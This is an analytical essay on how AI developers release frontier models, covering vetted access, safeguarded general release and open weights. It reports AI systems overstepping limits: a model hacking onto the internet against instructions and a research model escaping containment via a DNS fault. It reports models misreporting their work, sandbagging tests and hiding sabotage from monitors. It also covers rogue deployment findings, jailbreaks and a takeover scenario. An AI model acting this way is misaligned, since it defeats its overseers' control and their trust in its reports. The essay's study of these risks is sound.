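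By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch them*. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had caught in an earlier version. In June, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that tests of Mythos had also found flaws in secret US government systems.

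Anthropic published more detailed figures for open-source software, which anyone can read and small teams often maintain. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Anthropic and six outside firms had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that about 91% were real flaws, but confirmed only 62% as high or critical. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026) reports that one of the real flaws, in an encryption library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The library's maintainers have patched it.

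By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, or about 6%, according to figures from its public dashboard that Openwall (2026) reproduced. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws among them. Part of the delay was due to the short time since April, but many maintainers were also struggling with large numbers of poor bug reports written by other AI tools. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches, according to an Anthropic update quoted on longform.social.

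By 30 November, six months later, Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for only 629 of them, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If the May and November counts are comparable, the share of flaws with a confirmed patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The true number of patches may be higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

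The backlog shows that defenders need time. It also suggests that open-source maintainers needed people to fix flaws more than they needed a better way to find them. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it, and a list of thousands of unpatched flaws would be valuable to a thief. Mozilla did much better because its staff could repair its own code. Early access therefore seems to work best for organisations that control the software they examine and have the resources to fix it.

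Anthropic drew a similar lesson in June, when it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. It later offered grants for patching open-source software, SecurityWeek reported. In January 2027, it plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws, a third of the conventional time. The shorter period could leave users exposed if maintainers can't keep up.

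The security expert Bruce Schneier distrusted the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected the public to trust it. Anthropic had tried to address part of this problem in April by publishing cryptographic hashes for some unpatched flaws. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. It reveals nothing about the contents, but readers can use it later to verify that the document existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since.

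Outsiders can now check some findings in Anthropic's public ledger. The security company VulnCheck described one group of five findings that contained three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability. Five findings are too few to overturn the 91% from the larger review, but Anthropic took part in that review, and maintainers know best whether a flaw in their software matters.

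### Thirteen days for Gemini 4 Argon

Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon for similar reasons on 30 September 2026, giving it to Fairwind's members and other trusted testers. Thousands of Google's own employees were already using it. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the product, said that starting this way gave Google more confidence and got a model with strong defensive skills to defenders as soon as possible, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. Arab News reported that early testers used the model to find a flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals around the world. Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access.

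The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October Google released Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers worldwide, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. Google made that decision itself. It also announced stronger safeguards, including three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks, as the Italian site Punto Informatico reported. In its safety assessment, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached various danger thresholds, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*. Google also had commercial reasons to hurry, since it was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays.

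Argon's restriction lasted thirteen days, far less than the 90 that software makers conventionally get to repair a single flaw. More than six weeks into Project Glasswing, maintainers had patched only 6% of the flaws in open-source software that Anthropic had reported to them. Argon's restriction can't have given defenders time to repair much, and it probably did more to help Google test and improve its safeguards.

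Defenders kept one advantage after the general release, because Google gave Fairwind members a version of Argon without the cybersecurity guardrails. It also opened Fairwind to hundreds more partners. Anthropic had reached a similar arrangement with Mythos and Fable. At both companies, vetted access began as a stage before general release and became a permanent alternative that lets defenders do more with the model than everyone else.

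### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI applied the same reasoning to a discovery. On 5 December 2026, their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public.

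This resembles coordinated disclosure, but no single maintainer can repair a weakness in a widely used algorithm. Every organisation that relies on the algorithm has to replace it, often in old equipment. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for encryption that quantum computers should be unable to break, so organisations have a replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI each brought forward their move to those standards to the first half of 2027. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency learned the details from the US and confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

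If weaknesses are kept secret, an organisation that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't replace those first, and has to speed up its whole migration or wait. The secrecy may not last long either, since two companies made such discoveries independently. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Telling a government first makes sense if it warns others quickly, but otherwise gives it an advantage over everyone else, and some governments use such weaknesses to spy.

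### Leaks, favouritism and dangers without a patch

The press has reported unauthorised access to Mythos, so leaks are a real danger. Supporters of the policy can reply that leaked access is much less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can cut the intruder off and usually has a record of what the intruder did. The limits on users and the short-lived keys are meant to make such leaks rarer and shorter. But the risk grows as a programme expands. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and it could not vet that many applicants as closely as it vetted 50.

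The choice of partners raises a question of fairness. All eleven of Glasswing's outside launch partners are based in the United States, and most are very large companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access may have helped them against competitors as well as attackers. Small companies and foreign hospitals had to wait, although attackers could target them just as easily.

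Anthropic replies that fixing widely used software protects people who have never had access to the model. A patch for Linux or a major browser reaches users in every country, which is a good reason to begin with the organisations that maintain such software. This argument is weaker for a hospital that depends on specialised software or is slow to install updates. Later changes met part of the objection. The June expansion reached more countries, individuals can now apply for Defense Access, and Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (small pieces of text), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview once the credits had run out. The US government still influences who gets the highest tier, so foreign organisations that test critical systems depend on its cooperation.

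The argument is weakest for biological dangers. A software maintainer can write a patch in days and send it to millions of machines, but nobody can make people immune to a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute, and an attacker could change the pathogen to evade them. Early access for scientists might still lead to better detection and treatments, but it would never remove the weakness, so the developer could never safely give everyone the same abilities.

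Anthropic nevertheless offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted life scientists. The best justification is that legitimate research needs abilities that are too dangerous to release publicly, but that justification holds only while the vetting continues. Developers can hope that defenders' repairs will eventually make a wider release safer in cybersecurity, but in biology they would need safeguards that can withstand determined misuse, or they would have to restrict the most dangerous abilities indefinitely.

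## The case for general release with safeguards

Vetted access leaves out nearly everyone who would use a powerful model for harmless work. Supporters of general release would rather give everyone access and block the dangerous uses. They argue that a company can't find all of a model's faults until ordinary people use it, and that society adapts better to a series of small advances than to one large one.

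### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. The company releases a model, watches how people use it, corrects what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next, somewhat stronger model. Its staged release of GPT-2 was an early version. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described its safety framework as grounded in "science-driven assessments, iterative deployment, and continuous refinement".

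The argument starts from the limits of testing. A model will meet more situations than any company can set up in advance, and OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that "it is not possible to test this exhaustively". The company's fixed tests mostly check for failures it has already seen, such as an agent attacking systems outside its task. Real use adds situations that nobody thought of, and can also correct test results. OpenAI found that models which often think about what a test is checking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests had made those models look worse than they were, but still helped to show which models behaved better.

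OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives an example of learning from use. OpenAI had trained an unreleased model to work on a single task for long periods, and employees with limited access to it ran into new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried*. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

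Employees found those faults, so the example supports learning from use but doesn't show that the use has to be public. Members of the public do bring far more varied tasks than a company's staff, and only they can show whether safeguards get in the way of ordinary work. OpenAI said one purpose of its limited preview of GPT-5.6 was to learn "whether legitimate users can still complete normal work reliably and efficiently", in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-5.6*.

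The claim about small steps depends on how much time passes between them. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first offered in June 2026, did not reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. GPT-6 Astra reached it on 3 September. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Open-source maintainers, who already had a long backlog of unpatched flaws, could hardly have adapted to that change in one summer.

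### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic developed the Fable line to give the general public Mythos-level ability, with safeguards that "block or limit its performance in risky areas".

Suppose a member of the public asks Fable to debug a payroll program. The user gets the model's full ability because the request doesn't involve a dangerous field. If the same person asks for a working attack on a web browser, or for help making a toxin more potent, a classifier should either block the answer or pass the request to a weaker model that can explain the general subject but lacks the dangerous skill. A security team with approved access to Mythos could get a full answer to the browser request if the target was its own software. It would still get no help with the toxin, because its approval covers only cybersecurity.

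OpenAI has described its safeguards in more detail. Those for GPT-5.6 included refusals trained into the model, checks that run while it writes, warning signs from the user's account, and monitoring afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse requests more readily when an account looks high-risk, including requests that could be used for good or harm. Another system monitors for misaligned actions when the model uses tools.

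OpenAI says it uses so many barriers because "severe harm requires a chain of successful steps". If three independent barriers each missed one attack in ten, an attacker would get past all three only once in a thousand attempts. But someone who could try a thousand times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer also has to notice repeated attempts and close the account. In practice the barriers aren't fully independent, because a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the classifier.

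Anthropic has measured some of the performance that legitimate users lose because of the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work done through a computer's command line, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%, so Fable's users got about 96% of the improvement from Opus to Mythos. For most scientific work, general release with safeguards therefore looks far better than keeping the model from the public.

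Safeguards are a greater burden for people whose honest work resembles misuse. For two cybersecurity tests and one on protein design, Anthropic's comparison lists scores for Mythos but none for Fable, so it doesn't show how much capability an unapproved security researcher or biologist loses. It also doesn't show how often the safeguards block legitimate requests or weaken the answers in everyday use. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was better at avoiding needless refusals, but its overview gave no figures for either improvement.

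The design has two weaknesses. First, the dangerous abilities are still in the model, so a successful jailbreak could give a member of the public some of the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for a time after a reported jailbreak. Second, the safeguards mainly defend against misuse. If the underlying model is misaligned, both products will be too.

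### OpenAI's layers from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is mainly about misalignment. The company divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. It combines several protections at every stage so that no single failure leads directly to harm, but relies on different ones as the model gains more access.

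OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's alignment during research, so it relies mostly on containment. It trains frontier models without live internet access, limits what each program can do, separates the work from the underlying computers and cuts the whole cluster off from outside networks. Teams of its strongest models try to break out, to test whether the barriers would hold against a model of that ability.

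Once OpenAI employees start using the model for practical work, they can connect it to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Containment is then much less effective, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, real-time monitoring and controls that stop it from sending sensitive data to unauthorised places. OpenAI monitors all internal use that involves tools. The same protections apply after external release, when customers connect the model to systems that OpenAI doesn't control.

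An incident on 20 September tested this arrangement. A research model in training, which should have been offline, exploited a fault in the network's DNS settings (DNS translates website names into numerical addresses) and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. One safeguard therefore caught what another had missed, but people were slow to act on the warning. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though someone must still decide to give that order.

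GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three weeks earlier, shows how the company weighs these layers. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also resisted jailbreaks much better, but it was harder to monitor. When researchers told it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI judged that better alignment and wider monitoring still justified a broad release.

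An outside test was less favourable. Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulations, to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it trusts. A model can improve on most tasks while getting worse at one kind, but this result concerned whether the model stays within its authority, one of the areas where OpenAI had reported an improvement.

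### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It also fell short in how it told users about its work. In tests, it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe, and it gave false impressions of what it had and hadn't done. Engadget reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessors.

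In the fuller statement in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain said the company had to balance staying within scope against "avoiding laziness" when a task "hits friction". For example, an agent that has to repair a database but lacks the password might lazily give up, or it might overstep by finding and using a colleague's password. Training that rewards finished tasks can push a model towards overstepping, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy.

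The trade-off explains why the fault is hard to remove, but it explains only part of what went wrong. The agent in the example could have asked for the password, or done the rest of the job and said what it had left undone. A model can be persistent without misleading its user about what it did, so the second fault looks less like a side effect of making a model work harder.

Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but didn't want to leave such decisions to the company. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable rules from governments and thought slowing development was beside the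 point. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it strange that anyone would debate releasing it, but added that the public information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

News reports were inconsistent about whether OpenAI had delayed or dropped the model, sometimes within a single article. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* called the release "cancelled" and also described a "temporary pause".

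The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which wrote on 18 November of "holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when we need more time". By then it had published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the model's successor. OpenAI had therefore cancelled the October launch and moved on to a newer version without releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain had said that the company would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so it gave up one version but kept most of the work behind it. The decision didn't cover the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, which went on sale and which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares with its successor.

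The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the September decision. OpenAI had promised to look for the root cause of the faults and to reward the correct behaviour in further training. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI found that the model resisted jailbreaks less well at first, so it adjusted the model's refusals. The company also let fewer customers use the version with looser cybersecurity limits.

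OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was poor reporting to users. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse in that respect than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. This doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, because GPT-6.2 Astra may have been far more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra. But when Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed the bar, Jain didn't give a score that a model would have to reach, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra had improved enough or OpenAI had changed the bar.

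### Rare disasters and a bar that can move

Learning from use works well for faults that are common and do little damage. If an agent often leaves obstacles out of its reports, users complain, the developer collects examples and the next version improves. The method works much less well for rare, severe harm. Suppose a failure never appeared in a trial of 54,000 tasks that resembled real use. By a standard statistical rule, the developer could be 95% confident only that the failure happens no more than once in 18,000 tasks. If customers then gave the model ten million tasks a day, the failure could occur more than 500 times a day. General release would soon reveal it, but if the failure was a successful attack on a hospital, patients would already have been harmed.

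Supporters can reply that they want to block the most dangerous uses from the start and learn only from the rest. Developers can also learn about some rare dangers from frequent, harmless failures in testing. Each jailbreak that a paid tester reports reveals a gap in the safeguards without anyone having to build a weapon. This reply is strong for known kinds of misuse if the testers are as inventive as real attackers, but weaker for misalignment, where the developer may not know which behaviour to look for.

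A second reply is that the most serious incidents of 2026 didn't come from public use. The models that broke into Hugging Face were a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails and a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. Transformer reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the breach to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't aboard. General release with safeguards may therefore be less dangerous than careless testing without them. But the incidents also weaken the claim that companies need the public to discover serious faults, since these faults appeared before any customer had the models.

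Finding a fault in time does little good if the developer corrects only its visible effects. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, argued that iterative development can work if it leads the company to the underlying problem, but that a company that patches one symptom after another is "sitting on a time bomb". Barez made a similar point about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned both to search for the root cause and to train the model by rewarding better behaviour. The training could improve the model's results on the company's tests even if the search found nothing, so evidence from new situations, including real use, would count for more than a better score on the old tests.

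The other objection is that a company that sets its own safety standard can also change it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework because its models were reaching the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had just found that the coming Astra model might be at the Critical level. OpenAI can also apply the framework less strictly without rewriting it, because the company decides when the remaining risk is low enough. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* let the company's leaders reject their safety advisers' recommendations, with a board committee overseeing the decision.

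Supporters answer that a good standard has to change as companies learn, and much of OpenAI's old framework dated from 2023. The August changes also made several practices stricter. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring, paused two weeks of training meant to prepare a model for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. A month later it gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas a company that simply lowered its standard whenever a model fell short would have gone ahead. These sacrifices count in OpenAI's favour. The company could answer more of the objection by publishing the required score before it tests a model and explaining any later change, so that outsiders could see whether the model or the standard had changed.

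## The case against holding models back

A company that keeps a model from the public usually still uses it internally. Its engineers write code and its researchers run experiments with the model, and some of that work goes into the next one. For this reason, some people who take the dangers of AI seriously think delaying a release can make things worse. They want companies to give the public access to their strongest models sooner, through the companies' own servers. Supporters of open weights want companies to publish the weights themselves, because they object to a company controlling who can use a model.

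### The argument from secrecy

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues on safety grounds against secrecy. It tentatively advises companies not to delay a public release unless they also slow down development and their own use of the model. The post dates from around the end of June 2026, when Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for four months and the US government had restricted Claude Fable and GPT-5.6. The blog is linked to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

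The argument concerns two possible disasters, a misaligned AI seizing power and a small group of people using AI to do the same. A company uses its newest model to help develop a stronger one, which it releases and then uses to develop the next. The author thinks a safety check at release comes too late, even if a model able to seize power might do so only after its release, because a model's goals depend heavily on the earlier model that did the research. If the earlier model was misaligned or served only a few people, the same is probably true of its successor.

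In the scenario *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 takes over a company's research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, but a descendant of Agent-5 doesn't kill people until 2030. A safety test in 2030 would therefore come years after the decisive mistake.

The author also expects a late check to fail. A model capable of taking over could behave well during tests and outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to delay its release. It might escape, or someone might steal its weights. Even if none of this happened, competition would push the company to release such a useful model.

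Delaying release also does harm. People can respond only to what they know about, and in *AI 2027* only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving. The public has models that are months behind, and nobody acts effectively. Early release would give outside safety researchers better models to study and work with, and would spread abilities that a single company could otherwise use to gain an advantage over everyone else. The author thinks limited programmes such as Project Glasswing miss most of these benefits.

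Mythos Preview partly supports the point about public awareness. Anthropic published a long system card and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model, so the public learned a good deal about a model it couldn't use. But most readers couldn't check what they were told. If sceptics such as Tom's Hardware and Bruce Schneier could have tried the model, they might have been easier to convince or had better evidence against the company.

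### The exception for misuse

The author makes an exception for the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Delaying those models probably reduces the danger over the following weeks or months. The author finds the effect over one to five years unclear, since public use reveals risks and lets more defenders prepare. In the longer run, the author thinks delay is probably harmful, because safety may depend less on particular defences than on how well society has handled AI in general. The author expects that keeping the strongest models inside companies permanently would be expensive and fragile, and would leave society unprepared if public models suddenly became much more capable.

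Mythos did not qualify for the exception. The author thought it posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe and tentatively believed that Anthropic should have released it soon after training.

That sets a high bar for harm. People without security training could get a working exploit from Mythos Preview, and by late May open-source maintainers had patched few of the flaws it had found. If Anthropic had released the model in the spring without strong safeguards, criminals would probably have used it for many ordinary break-ins, even if none amounted to a catastrophe. The author's view is easier to defend for a version with safeguards. Claude Fable 5 let the public see what such a model could do in most fields.

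The author thinks faster AI research is plausibly the biggest downside of early release. Other developers could use the model in their own research or train their models on its answers, which would speed up the whole field and shrink the leader's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits are still greater. Anthropic, the author notes, has begun trying to stop customers from using its models for frontier AI research. Such a block slows competitors down, but it also leaves the company as the only one able to use the model for the work that worries the author most.

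One reader of the post replied that its reasoning calls for slowing development and internal use, not for releasing models faster. The author partly agrees. The author would prefer companies to publicly release models that can almost automate AI research before using them for that research, the reverse of the usual order. The author also accepts that delaying releases could be worthwhile as a first step towards slowing internal use, if people who support delays for this reason say so.

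### Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide they wrote at IAPS, an AI policy think tank. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and outside testers had access to GPT-5 for three weeks.

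If anything, these waits before launch have become shorter since GPT-4. But if models are improving quickly, even a short wait can hide a large difference in ability between a company's internal and public models. Anthropic also never put Mythos Preview on general release. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because those models would also help competitors.

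How much Mythos Preview sped up research is uncertain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity. But Anthropic judged that the model was not yet speeding up AI research dramatically. Both can be true, because research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. Anthropic's judgement counts against applying the *AI 2027* story directly to Mythos, though it could still fit a later model.

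Delaney and colleagues describe two ways an internal model could cause serious harm. The model might act on its own, for example by corrupting the data the company uses to train its successor or deliberately doing badly on safety tests. Or an employee might misuse the model or steal its weights, perhaps on behalf of a foreign government. Employees sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards in the versions customers use. In one respect, both dangers are greater inside the company than outside, because internal models often have access to training systems, private code and security controls.

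To test whether the first danger was realistic, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, including the models' unedited written reasoning (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge (summarised in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). Starting a small rogue deployment is very different from keeping it going or taking over a company. The Hugging Face breach happened a few months later.

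METR's study also weakens the case for early release, because outsiders examined four companies' internal models without the companies having to release them. But this required the companies' consent, and a few evaluators can't try everything that millions of users would.

### What companies should disclose

A company could keep a model unreleased and still tell outsiders how it uses the model internally. Laws in California and New York, along with the European Union's code of practice, already address internal use, but they leave developers a lot of freedom over what to report. Delaney and colleagues want a company to write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model. The report would explain why internal use is acceptably safe and include the strongest arguments against that conclusion.

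The guide organises the evidence around means, motive and opportunity. Suppose a company gives a new coding model access to its training systems. For means, the company would report how well the model can hack or hide its reasoning. For motive, it would place the model in situations where the model appears to be unwatched, and report any misbehaviour during real work. For opportunity, it would list the systems the model can enter and explain how well monitoring would catch it. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a lack of ability to fail first as models improve. In the long run, they expect to depend most on evidence about motive, which is hard to get because models can pretend to be aligned.

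If a new model or a serious incident undermines the earlier safety argument, the company should send regulators an updated one within 14 days. Otherwise it should report every three months. The public would get a summary, and regulators would get nearly everything. The measures against dishonest employees would go in a confidential annex so that thieves couldn't use them as a guide.

The guide compares an internal model's risk with that of AI systems already public. By that standard, a company whose internal models get far ahead of its public ones has more to justify, which fits the AI Futures author's concern about that gap.

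Charnock and colleagues, at the research programme MATS, suggest more specific questions: how long a model works without a person steering it, what share of the changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. They acknowledge that the answers could reveal business secrets or help a misaligned model evade its safeguards. News that one company was moving computing power to internal research could also lead its competitors to do the same. They propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or auditors under confidentiality agreements.

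Disclosure of this kind would answer much of the objection to secrecy. It would do less about concentrated power, because knowing that a company has a much stronger model doesn't give people access to it.

### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights want people to have the model itself. A researcher who studies a model through a company's servers sees only the outputs the company allows, and the company can change or retire the model during an experiment. With the weights, the researcher can examine how the model works internally, retrain it, and repeat the experiment years later. Özcan and colleagues note that some developers also believe public scrutiny finds safety problems more thoroughly than internal testing does.

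The evidence on wider benefits is suggestive. GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. It also counted many more contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Özcan and colleagues concede that few studies measure what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they rely partly on research about open-source software, whose findings may not carry over to models that need far more computing power.

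Open weights also let other companies compete to run the same model. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights would let others serve the customers it had to turn away. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", though OpenAI has an interest in selling access to its own models.

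Some developers and governments also want to avoid depending on a foreign company. The French developer Mistral has presented open weights as a way for France to gain independence in AI, and in late October it published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, The Next Web reported. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. Ergo passed 65% of tasks in Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A developer can therefore offer many of the benefits of open weights without publishing one of the most capable models.

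The remaining argument is that nobody can take away a model that users have downloaded. When a US export order led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5, every user lost access, including those who had done nothing wrong. A hospital running a downloaded model on its own computers could have kept using it.

In practice, companies still control much of the access to a large open-weight model. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That is far too large for a home computer, so most people must use the model through a company that can afford the hardware. A firm that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year also needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. But customers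 can choose among several hosts, and no host can withdraw the model from everyone.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing cyber data

Open-weight developers became more cautious about cyberattacks during 2026. Before Moonshot published K3's weights, British and American government institutes tested the model together. K3 complied with requests to help with attacks (*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, The Decoder). It was less skilled than the best closed models. With those models' safeguards off, they ran code of the tester's choice on an average of 20 of 41 targets, while K3 did so on none (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The American standards agency NIST cautioned that its overall estimate of K3's hacking ability rested on this one set of tasks. Moonshot published the weights as promised, though under a restrictive licence (*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*).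 Z.ai, another Chinese developer, delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk.

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the text and practice tasks it used to train K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding material, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express. It began offering the model through its own servers on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

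To measure the filtering's effect, Moonshot had the model try to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The filtered model solved 81.0% of the problems, and a similar unfiltered version solved 90.5%. The earlier K3 had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. This is probably because finding and exploiting flaws draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

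Moonshot said it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro meets that aim on ExploitBench, the test that the two governments had used for K3. Moonshot reported a score of 74.7%, against 91.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another Chinese model, beat K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test, with 85.7%. But under this aim, each open-weight release can be more dangerous than the one before, as long as some closed model stays ahead. According to Import AI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had already found that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity.

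Moonshot's two scores also describe K3.1 Pro only as published, so they don't show how much hacking ability an attacker could add by training it further. Removing material before training should protect better than teaching a model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the skill, and further training can remove the refusal. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model on the missing material, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in its own tests.

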